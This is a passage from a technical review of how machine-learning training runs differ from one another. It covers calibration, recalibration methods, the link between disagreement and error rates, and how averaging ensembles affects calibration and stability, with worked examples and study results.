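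Individual predictions vary even more when researchers also change how they build the model. Besides redrawing the training sample, Barreñada and colleagues varied the type of model, how it handled missing values, how some measurements were defined and which hospital supplied the data. With 10,000 training patients, the average 95% range for a patient was 0.39, compared with 0.04 when only the sample changed. At a threshold of 0.1, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority decision about a patient, compared with 1%. Yet the average calibration index stayed between 0.09 and 0.11. More data hardly reduced the disagreement, because the modelling choices still differed.

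A calibration curve that looks good overall can also hide an error at the threshold. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of model on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. A logistic regression and a neural network both had a c-statistic of 0.84, and the researchers judged both to be well calibrated. But at a threshold of 2%, the regression flagged 98% of the patients with a clot and the network only 82%. According to the reported figures, about 5% of the patients the network placed below the threshold had a clot. If so, the network underestimated these patients' risk, and the comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears that calibrated models can disagree.

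### Tests of recalibration

Recalibration needs cases that the model was not trained on, and setting them aside can make the model less stable. Riley and Collins tested this with a random forest for 752 of the heart-attack patients. They used *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic regression with the model's own score as the only predictor. The average prediction error was 0.019 when they trained the forest on all 752 patients without recalibration, and 0.045 when they trained it on 452 and used the other 300 for Platt scaling.

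Riley and Collins attribute the increase mainly to the smaller training set. The recalibration step probably added some noise too, because the 300 patients would include only about 21 deaths at a death rate of 7%. They don't report a forest trained on 452 patients without Platt scaling, so we can't separate the two effects.

Hsu and du Pin Calmon applied Platt scaling to decision trees and random forests on three datasets. They measured conflict between models by *Rashomon capacity*. For yes-or-no predictions, it is 1 when all good models give a person the same score and 2 when one model gives a score of 0 and another a score of 1. The table shows the average capacity for the 1% of people with the highest values.

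| Dataset | Kind of model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (UCI Adult) | Decision tree | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| Income (UCI Adult) | Random forest | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Decision tree | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| School mathematics (HSLS) | Decision tree | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| School mathematics (HSLS) | Random forest | 1.00 | 1.04 |

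Conflict among the decision trees fell slightly, while conflict among the forests stayed the same or rose. Some of these changes are larger than they look on the capacity scale. For two models with scores equally far from 0.5, a capacity of 1.01 corresponds to scores of about 0.43 and 0.57, and a capacity of 1.07 corresponds to scores of about 0.32 and 0.68. The fall from 1.72 to 1.68 on the income data is negligible, since both values correspond to scores close to 0 and 1.

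The rise may occur because a forest averages many trees, which can make its scores too moderate. Platt scaling would then stretch the scores and any differences between them. This is a guess, because Hsu and du Pin Calmon don't report how well calibrated the models were before scaling. They conclude that calibration could be a partial solution.

In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, Cavus (2026) measured calibration and disagreement on nine credit datasets. For each dataset, a program trained up to 20 models of different kinds, including boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and regressions. Cavus kept those that ranked applicants nearly as well as the best model and recalibrated each one separately using three methods, which were Platt scaling, a more flexible variant called beta calibration, and *isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never decreases to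 the observed frequencies. Disagreement for each applicant was the share of the other models whose label, at a threshold of 0.5, differed from the best model's.

Recalibration reduced disagreement in the five datasets where the original models had the clearest calibration errors. Cavus reports that average disagreement for people in the less common outcome class fell from 13.8% to between 8.4% and 9.8%, depending on the method. In two small datasets (1,319 and 1,000 cases) with models that were already well calibrated, both calibration error and disagreement rose after recalibration. Cavus calls this the "over-calibration paradox" and suggests that the flexible methods fitted noise in the recalibration samples, which had only 264 and 200 cases.

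That explanation is plausible. If a step of the staircase near 0.5 is estimated from 20 cases, its height has a standard error of about 0.11, enough to move many people across the threshold. But two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule, and the measured rise in calibration error may be partly due to chance. With 200 test cases spread evenly over ten bins and an event rate of 30%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.08.

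Disagreement may also have fallen because the calibrated models predicted "no" for nearly everyone. In the five datasets where it fell, only about 5% to 20% of people had the less common outcome, and calibrated models seldom give anyone a probability above 0.5 when an event is that rare. Testing at several thresholds would show whether the models also agreed more about who was at higher risk.

Cavus compares different algorithms trained with fixed seeds rather than repeated runs of one algorithm. Different algorithms often distort probabilities in different ways, and recalibration can remove those differences by putting all the models on the same scale. Repeated runs of one algorithm are more likely to share a distortion, so there is less disagreement for recalibration to remove. Hsu and du Pin Calmon's comparison is closer to retraining because it keeps trees and forests separate. In that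 comparison, recalibration reduced conflict only slightly or increased it.

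## When does agreement among training runs show how often they are right?

Agreement among training runs shows how often they are right if the vote share, the fraction of runs that give a case a certain label, is calibrated. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives the example of pictures that 30–40% of independently trained networks call a cat. If the vote share is calibrated, 30–40% of those pictures are cats. This calibration is a property of the learning procedure and doesn't depend on the probabilities that any single model gives.

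### Calibrated votes and calibrated scores

The vote share $v(x)$ is the fraction of all the models a procedure could produce that answer "yes" for case $x$. The votes are calibrated if, for each $v$, the event occurs in a fraction $v$ of the cases with vote share $v$. A procedure's votes and scores can each be calibrated without the other being so.

In the two-feature example, the A-model and the B-model have perfectly calibrated scores, but their votes are not calibrated, because every run predicts "yes" for cases with both features and the event occurs in only 90% of those cases.

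As an example of the reverse, suppose a run predicts the outcome of each new case by picking a training case of the same type at random, copying its outcome and giving that outcome a probability of 1. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the outcome of the most similar training case, behave much like this when each run is trained on new data.

| Type of case | Case-level frequency η | Vote share, A-model or B-model | Vote share, copying |
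|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The copying procedure's votes match the frequencies exactly, but its scores are far too extreme. When a run assigns an event a probability of 1, the event occurs only 66% of the time.

If the votes of Cooper and colleagues' models were calibrated, half of the people with an evenly split vote, like Individual 2, would reoffend. Checking this would require records of whether people with such votes reoffended.

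### From votes to the error rate

Two independent runs disagree on a case if one votes "yes" and the other "no". The probability of this is

$$v(1-v) + (1-v)v = 2v(1-v).$$

Now take all the cases with vote share $v$ and let $c$ be the fraction in which the event occurs. A run is wrong if it votes "yes" and the event doesn't occur, or votes "no" and it does. Its error rate on these cases is therefore

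$$v(1-c) + (1-v)c.$$

If the votes are calibrated, $c = v$, and the chance that a run is wrong is also $2v(1-v)$. Averaged over all cases, the disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, prove this result for any number of classes and call it the *generalization disagreement equality*. One can therefore estimate how often the runs are wrong without knowing any outcomes.

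The copying procedure satisfies the equality, because its disagreement and error rates are both $(0.18+0.5+0.5+0.18)/4 = 34\%$. The A-model and the B-model have a lower error rate, 30%, but don't satisfy the equality because their expected disagreement rate is only 25%. Satisfying the equality therefore doesn't show that a procedure is good.

Subtracting the two expressions shows where the difference comes from. Cases with vote share $v$ contribute

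$$(c - v)(1 - 2v)$$

to the error rate minus the disagreement rate. For cases with both features, this is $(0.9-1)(1-2) = 0.1$. Cases with neither feature also contribute 0.1 and the two middle types contribute nothing, so the average is 0.05, the difference between 30% and 25%.

The error rate is higher than the disagreement rate when votes are too one-sided, and lower when they are too even. The two rates can be equal even when votes are miscalibrated, because miscalibration near an even vote has little effect on the gap between them, and miscalibrations in opposite directions can cancel out.

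The equality between disagreement and error holds on average across cases, not for each case. If ten cases each have a vote share of 0.9 for an event, and the event occurs in nine of them, two runs disagree on each case with probability 0.18, so the expected number of disagreements is 1.8. A run is wrong about each of the nine with probability 0.1 and about the tenth with probability 0.9, so its expected number of errors is also 1.8. But half of those expected errors fall on the tenth case, which nobody can identify from the votes because all ten cases have the same vote share.

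*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the same equality in terms of bias and variance. With two classes, the error rate splits into

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] + \mathbb{E}[(v-Y)^2].$$

The first term is the run-to-run variance of the label, which is half the disagreement rate. The second is the Brier score of the vote share. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate exactly when run-to-run variance makes up half of the error rate. For the A-model and the B-model, the terms are 0.125 and 0.175, so too much of the error is common to all runs for the two rates to be equal.

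So a perfectly stable procedure has calibrated votes only if it is never wrong. A procedure that always produced the A-model, for example, would have a disagreement rate of zero and an error rate of 30%. If developers make runs agree more often without making them more accurate, agreement becomes a worse guide to accuracy.

Even without calibrated votes, the limit from an earlier section still holds: the runs' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate.

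### Experiments with pairs of networks

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate samples disagree about as often as each is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that this nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data. They trained pairs of image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and on two similar datasets, until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. Each row below gives averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

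| What differs between runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Calibration error of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of the pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

The last column shows how far the vote shares are from the actual frequencies, summed over all ten classes. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed this sum. In the table, the gap is between a quarter and a third of that limit.

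When the runs shared their training pictures, disagreement was about three percentage points too low, probably because accidental patterns in the shared sample misled every run in the same way and made the votes too one-sided. Across all the networks that Jiang and colleagues tested on these datasets, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate when runs trained on separate data and 1 to 1.3 times when they shared data. With shared data, a disagreement rate of 10% between two seeds would suggest an error rate between 10% and 13%.

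The researchers also varied the networks' width, depth and batch size, and the disagreement rate rose and fell with the error. The squared correlation between the two was generally above 0.85. It fell to around 0.7 when they compared only networks trained with altered copies of the pictures, or only networks trained without them. Disagreement is therefore better at detecting large differences in accuracy than small ones.

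Two runs are enough to estimate the average disagreement rate, which covers thousands of cases, but not the vote share of a single case. With two runs, the calibration error of the votes was 0.42 to 0.46. Even with the copying procedure, whose underlying votes are perfectly calibrated, the event occurs only 74% of the time when two runs both answer "yes", because cases with a vote share well below 1 often get two "yes" votes too.

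The fine-tuned RoBERTa models from Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, fit the equality much less well. The figures here are calculated from the models' reported accuracy and agreement.

| Task | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 14.9% | 5.2% |
| Word meanings (WiC) | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 26.8% | 32.4% |

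On BoolQ, using disagreement between runs to estimate the models' error rate would give a little over a third of the true rate. Two runs of Hoque and Hossain's larger model show the same pattern. Each was wrong on 39 items, but they disagreed on only 17.

All these runs began from one pretrained model, so they may have inherited the same mistakes. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues also tested pretrained networks on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on one style and tested on all four, and the equality held approximately for all but three combinations of training and test style. One exception was training on photographs and testing on sketches.

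### Sixty thousand runs of one procedure

Calibrated votes also let researchers predict how much a test score will vary from run to run. Jordan tested this by training a small image network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, the networks classified an average of 94.42% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. The standard deviation across runs was 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

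Most of this variation was luck with particular test pictures. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs were only 0.02 points better than average.

Errors on different pictures were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks got test picture 776 right, and 60.7% got picture 796 right. If these successes were independent, $0.362 \times 0.607 = 21.97\%$ of the networks would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

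If errors are independent, the variance of the test error is the sum of the variances for the single pictures, divided by $n^2$:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get picture $i$ wrong. This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against the 0.149 that Jordan observed. The small excess measures how much the networks really differ in quality. Since variances add, the remainder is about $\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2} \approx 0.034$. Jordan's more exact estimate is that accuracy on the underlying distribution, meaning on an unlimited supply of similar pictures, has a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

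#### The formula for two classes

When there are only two classes, one can predict the variance from the error rate alone. Whether or not the event occurs, the label for a case with vote share $v$ is wrong with variance $v(1-v)$, half the probability that two runs disagree. With calibrated votes, the average of this is half the error rate. The variance of the error rate on a test set of $n$ cases is then approximately

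$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}.$$

For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test cases, this gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. The usual binomial variance, $\text{error}(1-\text{error})/n$, gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. That estimate is too high because the formula treats every case as equally likely to go wrong, while in practice most cases are right in nearly every run.

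Jordan checked the formula on 511 yes-or-no tasks, each made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The formula's predictions explained 99.6% of the differences between tasks in how much test scores varied between runs. With $k$ classes, calibrated votes imply that test scores have a variance of at least $\text{error rate}/(nk)$, so the scores must vary between runs unless the procedure makes no errors.

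The full version of the formula for two classes has a second term, for true differences in quality:

$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\text{Var}(\text{true error rate}).$$

The short version works only when this term is small, which calibrated votes don't guarantee.

#### Constant quality, changing answers

Training runs can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on many answers. In a separate experiment with 128 passes through the data, Jordan found that two networks with different seeds disagreed on about 519 of the test pictures (5.19%). If test scores varied as much as they did after 64 passes, the two networks would typically differ by only about 21 correct answers, so they would be right on almost equal numbers of the disputed pictures.

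An organisation that cares only about average accuracy can therefore use almost any of these runs. But the label for about one picture in twenty depends on which run it chooses, and in another application the affected cases could be loan applicants or patients.

Very small changes can cause this much disagreement. When Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else, the resulting network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of pictures, almost as many as with different seeds. Varying only the starting weights gave nearly the same spread in test scores as varying them together with the data order and the random alterations of the pictures (0.158 and 0.160 points). After long training, any one source of randomness can therefore produce the full variation, so it makes little sense to ask how much each contributes. After short training, each source alone produced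 less variation than all three together.

### Where quality does change between runs

Jordan also found procedures whose runs differ in overall quality. The last column of the following table gives an estimate of the variation that would remain with unlimited test data.

| Procedure | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
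| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, sentence pairs | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, sentence pairs | 2.24 | 2.08 |

BERT-base and BERT-large are two sizes of a language model from 2018. Jordan fine-tuned each one 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For BERT-base, almost all the variation in test scores came from the limited number of test sentences, so trying many seeds and keeping the best would gain little. Some BERT-large runs really were better than others, and a good validation score was evidence of a good model.

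The same ImageNet networks differed more in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than on ordinary photographs. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.07 percentage points on a new collection of ordinary photographs, 0.18 on the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R, and 0.26 on a set of sketches.

True accuracy can vary between runs only if a run's errors on different cases are correlated. This would happen if, say, some seeds produced networks that rely more on outlines, which help with every sketch. Jordan found that networks that were better than average on sketches also tended to be better on ImageNet-R, which has many sketch-like pictures, but did not establish the cause.

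### The circularity objection

In their reply to Jiang and colleagues, Kirsch and Gal object that the method is circular. Disagreement is a reliable estimate of error only if the votes are calibrated on the data in question. Checking calibration requires labels, and anyone who has labels can count the errors directly. With 200 labelled cases and an error rate of 10%, for example, the direct estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

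Checking calibration once and relying on it afterwards is of little help in estimating an old model's error rate. That rate stays the same while the population does, so there is little need to estimate it again, and if the population changes, the old check may no longer apply. The method is still useful for comparing new models on a familiar kind of data, as Jiang and colleagues did when they varied the networks' design.

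Kirsch and Gal also argue that the theorem is less deep than it looks, because it follows almost immediately from calibration. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate the runs would have if outcomes occurred as often as the votes imply. Calibration requires the votes to match the outcomes at every vote share, while the equality between disagreement and error requires only one average to match. The equality also holds for a single model. If its probabilities are calibrated for every class, two labels drawn from them for each case will differ as often as the first label is wrong.

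To test whether calibration can be taken for granted, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. They measured calibration first on the pictures the networks agreed on most, then gradually added more disputed ones. As they did, calibration got worse by every measure on both datasets, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The networks' votes were therefore least reliable as probabilities on disputed pictures and on CINIC-10, where users would most want to know the error rate.

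Yet the gap between error and disagreement hardly grew, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the calibration measures don't explain why disagreement predicts error so well. The two-class formula above may partly explain this, since disputed cases have vote shares nearer to 0.5, where even badly calibrated votes add little to the gap.

After seeing a draft of the criticism, Jiang and colleagues acknowledged in the final version of their paper that having to check calibration with labels would defeat the purpose of the method. They maintained that one can probably assume calibration when the test data resemble the training data. The RoBERTa results are a reason to doubt this for fine-tuned language models, since Zhou and colleagues tested the models on the tasks they had been trained for.

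#### An explanation without calibration

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) later tried to explain the equality without assuming calibration. They compared what 20 networks with different seeds had learned from CIFAR-10. They treated recurring patterns in each network's last layer as features and matched them across networks. A few features were common and many were rare, and more networks had learned the common ones.

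Pictures with few features tended to get more one-sided votes than pictures with many. This goes against Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view account, described in an earlier section, in which a picture with many recognisable features should be easy for every network.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter then built a simplified model with two classes. Each picture has either a few common features or many rare ones. Each network learns a limited number of features and is more likely to learn the common ones. A network classifies a picture correctly if it has learned at least one of the picture's features, and otherwise guesses. In simulations, error and disagreement stayed close when the numbers of common and rare features kept a fixed ratio, but diverged when only the number of rare features increased.

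This led to two predictions, which the researchers tested on real pictures. The first was that merging the ten classes into larger ones should not change the gap between the error rate and the disagreement rate, and the gap stayed at 4 to 5 percentage points. The second was that changing the mix of pictures should change the gap. To test this, they sorted the pictures by how blue they were, divided them into five groups and trained networks on each group. The gap ranged from 5 to 10 points. In the middle group, the error rate was 41% and the disagreement rate was 31%.

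They take this as the first natural dataset on which votes are miscalibrated without any shift between training and test data. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the networks for the colour groups also made about twice as many errors. The gap between disagreement and error was 15–24% of the error rate in the colour groups and about 20–25% in the merged and original classes. By that measure, sorting by colour did not make disagreement a worse guide to error, and the two were only approximately equal even without it.

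### Later tests on unfamiliar data

In the largest recent test, *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an easier question, whether agreement can rank models by accuracy on unfamiliar data. They compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, one of them based on how often models agree, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets that differ from the training data. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and −1 if it is exactly reversed.

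The agreement method had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, including 0.93 on ImageNet-R. On two medical datasets, models that agreed more with others tended to be less accurate. The correlation was −0.64 for tissue images from a different hospital and −0.53 for chest X-rays of women who were ill. Yu and colleagues suggest that methods fail on groups such as these women because models learn misleading associations and apply them with great confidence. Models that have learned the same misleading association would agree on the same wrong answers.

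They also measured the calibration of the votes on two of the unfamiliar datasets, ImageNet-R and a set of cell images from new laboratory batches. Calibration was poor on both and much worse on the cell images, yet agreement ranked the models on the cell images almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. This supports Kirsch and Gal's view that calibration doesn't explain why disagreement works well in practice. But a good ranking is no evidence that disagreement equals error, because a ranking can be right even if every estimate of accuracy is ten points too high.

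It is also unclear whether separate training data generally improve calibration, as they did for the votes in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) reports that, for networks that outline structures in medical images, groups trained on the same data with different seeds were better calibrated than groups whose members each trained on a different part of the data. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the parts overlap in this kind of training, whereas Jiang and colleagues used samples with no pictures in common.

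## What does combining several training runs do to calibration and stability?

Training runs are usually combined by averaging their predicted probabilities or taking a vote over their predicted labels. Averaging makes the scores more stable and usually more accurate, but less confident. The lower confidence improves calibration if the individual models were overconfident and worsens it if they were already well calibrated.

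### Averaging two calibrated models

Take one A-model and one B-model from the two-feature example. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.21.

| Type of case | Case-level frequency η | A-model | B-model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average has a better Brier score, 0.19, but it isn't calibrated. The event occurs in 90% of the cases with a score of 0.7 and in 10% of those with a score of 0.3. The average is *underconfident*, meaning its scores are too close to the overall rate of 0.5.

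Each single model's Brier score includes a grouping loss of 0.04. The average has no grouping loss because it separates all the groups whose frequencies differ, but it has a calibration loss of 0.02. Recalibration can remove that loss by replacing 0.7 with 0.9 and 0.3 with 0.1, which lowers the Brier score to 0.17, the best possible value. Recalibrating the A-model or the B-model alone would not change its predictions.

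The average is underconfident because the two models use different information. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of two well-calibrated doctors. One sees only a patient's MRI scan and the other only a blood test, and each gives the patient a 0.9 chance of being healthy. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor, but the average of the two forecasts is still 0.9.

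The two-feature example works the same way. Let $a$ be 1 for cases with feature A and −1 for the rest, and define $b$ likewise for feature B. Then

$$\eta = 0.5 + 0.2a + 0.2b, \qquad \text{average} = 0.5 + 0.1a + 0.1b.$$

The average gives each feature half the weight it should. Satopää shows that averages generally give the right weight to information that all forecasters share and too little to information that only some of them have. In the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of forecasts about world events, moving the average forecasts away from 0.5 significantly reduced their squared error.

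### How underconfident the average is

The amount of underconfidence depends on how much the models disagree. For one case, let $D$ be the average squared distance between the predictions of $M$ models and their mean $\bar f$. Two identities then hold:

$$(\bar f - Y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_r (f_r - Y)^2 - D,$$

$$\bar f(1-\bar f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_r f_r(1-f_r) + D.$$

In the first line, the average's actual Brier score is better than its members' mean score by $D$. The second line concerns the *expected score*, $f(1-f)$, which is the Brier score a prediction $f$ would get on average if the event really had probability $f$. The average's expected score is worse than its members' mean expected score by $D$.

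For a calibrated model, the expected and actual scores are equal when averaged over all cases. So if every member is calibrated, the averaged forecast's actual score is better than its expected score by twice the mean of $D$. Krüger (2026) proves this for a large family of scores, including the Brier score, in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*.

In the two-feature example, the two models each differ from their average by 0.2 on half of the cases, so the mean of $D$ is $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$. The average's expected score is $(0.21+0.25+0.25+0.21)/4 = 0.23$ and its actual score is 0.19, a difference of 0.04, as the theorem predicts.

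The average of several calibrated models' forecasts cannot be calibrated if the models ever disagree. Hora proved this for forecasts of continuous quantities in 2004, and Ranjan and Gneiting for yes-or-no events in 2010. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to any number of forecasts with any fixed positive weights, and showed that the combined forecast is always too uncertain. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, apply this result to neural networks that differ only in their random initialization.

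Krüger calls a forecast "realistic" if its expected and actual scores are equal, and notes that this is a weaker property than calibration. A realistic forecast may still be miscalibrated, because overconfidence at some scores can cancel underconfidence at others.

Since $D$ measures both the gain in accuracy and the underconfidence from averaging, averaging models that rarely disagree has little effect on either. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, concludes that combining forecasts is unlikely to improve accuracy if they use much the same methods and information. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested six large pretrained models for data in tables on 153 tasks and found that they mostly failed on the same cases, which limited the gain from combining them. Averaging preserved their calibration, but training another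 model to combine their outputs did not.

For a continuous quantity such as wind speed, forecasts can be combined by averaging their quantiles instead of their probabilities. Quantiles are the values below which given fractions of a distribution lie. Suppose one network predicts a normal distribution with mean 7 and another predicts one with mean 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of 1.8. Averaging the quantiles gives a normal distribution with mean 8.5 and standard deviation 1. Schulz and Lerch found that quantile averaging gave better forecasts of wind gusts. Krüger shows that averaging the quantiles of calibrated forecasts doesn't produce a calibrated forecast either, though the result is less spread out than when probabilities are averaged.

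### Why averaging often helps neural networks

The theorem assumes that the members are calibrated, but single neural networks are often overconfident. Averaging then moves their scores in the right direction.

In the noise example from the section on recalibration, each run predicts η plus an independent random error, and recalibration moves its scores a fifth of the way towards the overall event rate. For this example, the table compares averaging ten runs with and without recalibrating them first.

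| Prediction | Calibration slope | Mean squared distance from η | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, as trained | 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |
| One run, recalibrated | 1.00 | 0.0080 | 0.080 |
| Average of ten runs, as trained | 0.98 | 0.0010 | 0.032 |
| Average of ten recalibrated runs | 1.22 | 0.0022 | 0.025 |

Averaging the original runs almost eliminates their overconfidence, because it removes most of the noise that caused it. Averaging the recalibrated runs also removes the noise, but the averaged scores stay a fifth too close to the overall rate, no matter how many runs are included.

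When runs disagree because their estimates are noisy, their plain average is close to the truth. When they disagree because they use different features, as the A- and B-models do, developers have to move the average further from the overall rate. Real networks may disagree for both reasons, so developers need held-out data to find out how much to adjust the average.

Experiments with networks trained from different seeds agree with this account. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) averaged the predictions of 30 networks on each of three datasets and found the averages consistently less confident than the single networks. Lower confidence improves calibration if the single networks are overconfident, but typically harms it if they are already calibrated or underconfident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) found that the average worked well on CIFAR-100 images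 even when its members were poorly calibrated. However, making the members well calibrated did not remove the need to recalibrate the average.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether to recalibrate networks individually or together. They used *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. On CIFAR-10, choosing a separate constant for each of four networks made the individual networks better calibrated but their average worse. Choosing one constant to suit the average improved the average's calibration on three of four tasks, though often only slightly, and could worsen it on the fourth, a small dataset of chemical compounds.

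They also compared two rules for when to stop training. One stopped each network when its own performance on held-out data no longer improved. The other stopped all the networks when their average no longer improved. The second rule trained the networks for longer, which generally made the individual networks less well calibrated. The average became more accurate, and its calibration improved on three tasks and stayed the same on the fourth. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further benefit. A developer who plans to deploy an average should therefore evaluate the average, because the settings that suit it can make the individual networks less well calibrated.

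*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) combined six classifiers of different designs. Their plain average was the best calibrated of all the methods compared, with an ECE of 0.019, but no combination was significantly more accurate than the best single model. All six models were wrong on the same 52 test images (3.25%), and averaging can't correct such shared errors.

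*When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026) found the opposite pattern on microscope images of tissue. A plain ensemble of models built on different pretrained networks was more accurate than the best single model, but its calibration was not consistently better. On one task with three pretrained networks, the reported percentages imply that the ensemble's ECE was only about 6% lower. These two studies combined models of different designs rather than repeated runs of one procedure, so they show only that calibration and accuracy don't always improve together.

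### What averaging does to stability

Averaging removes only the variation that differs between the runs being averaged. If $M$ runs use the same training data and different seeds, the variance of their average for one case is

$$V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{M}.$$

Here $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between seeds on the same data, averaged over possible training samples. $V_{\text{data}}$ is the variance that would remain between training samples after averaging unlimited seeds on each. More runs shrink the $V_{\text{seed}}$ term but leave $V_{\text{data}}$ unchanged.

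The remaining term can make up most of the total. In Miller and Blume's simulation, changing only the seed produced little more than a quarter as much spread among neural networks as fresh data did. If these spreads behave like standard deviations, averaging away all the seed variation would reduce the total spread by only about 4%. Someone who compared two such ensembles trained on the same data would find them almost identical and could easily overestimate how stable the procedure is.

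The gain from further runs also falls off quickly. Averaging $M$ runs achieves, on average, a fraction $1-1/M$ of the improvement in Brier score that unlimited runs would give over a single run, so ten runs achieve 90% and twenty achieve 95%. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, observed this in ensembles of up to 100 networks that predicted El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, in simulated climates. Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities levelled off at about 10 to 20 networks. Under a simulated future climate, the networks' predictions differed more, and averaging them improved the Brier score by more.

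Averaging can stabilise a score without stabilising the label. For a case with only feature A in the two-feature example, averaging 101 runs cuts the standard deviation of the score from 0.2 to 0.02. But the average is above the threshold of 0.5 whenever at least 51 of the runs are A-models, which still happens half the time, so the label is as unpredictable as before.

#### Resampling the training data

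If chance variation in the training sample determines which feature looks better, as in the earlier example with 400 training cases, every seed leads to the same model and averaging over seeds has no effect. *Bagging* is meant for this situation, as it trains each model on a different random resample of the training data and combines the results.

In the 400-case example, roughly three-quarters of the resamples would favour feature A, so a case with only feature A would get a bagged score of about 0.6 instead of 0.7. If another training sample had favoured B by the same margin, the score would be about 0.4. The share of resamples that favour A varies between original samples and is about equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the bagged score is therefore about $0.4/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.12$, compared with 0.20 without bagging. Using more resamples cannot lower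 it further, because they all come from the same original sample.

In bagging, each resample leaves out some of the training cases. Fredsgaard and Schmidt note that this often weakens individual neural networks so much that the ensemble performs worse. Developers therefore usually vary only the seed, which leaves the sampling variation in place.

#### Cost

An ensemble of $M$ models takes about $M$ times as much computation to train and run as a single model. This matters little for small datasets. Cooper and colleagues report that their method takes under an hour on the common fairness datasets. For large pretrained models, the extra computation is often prohibitive.

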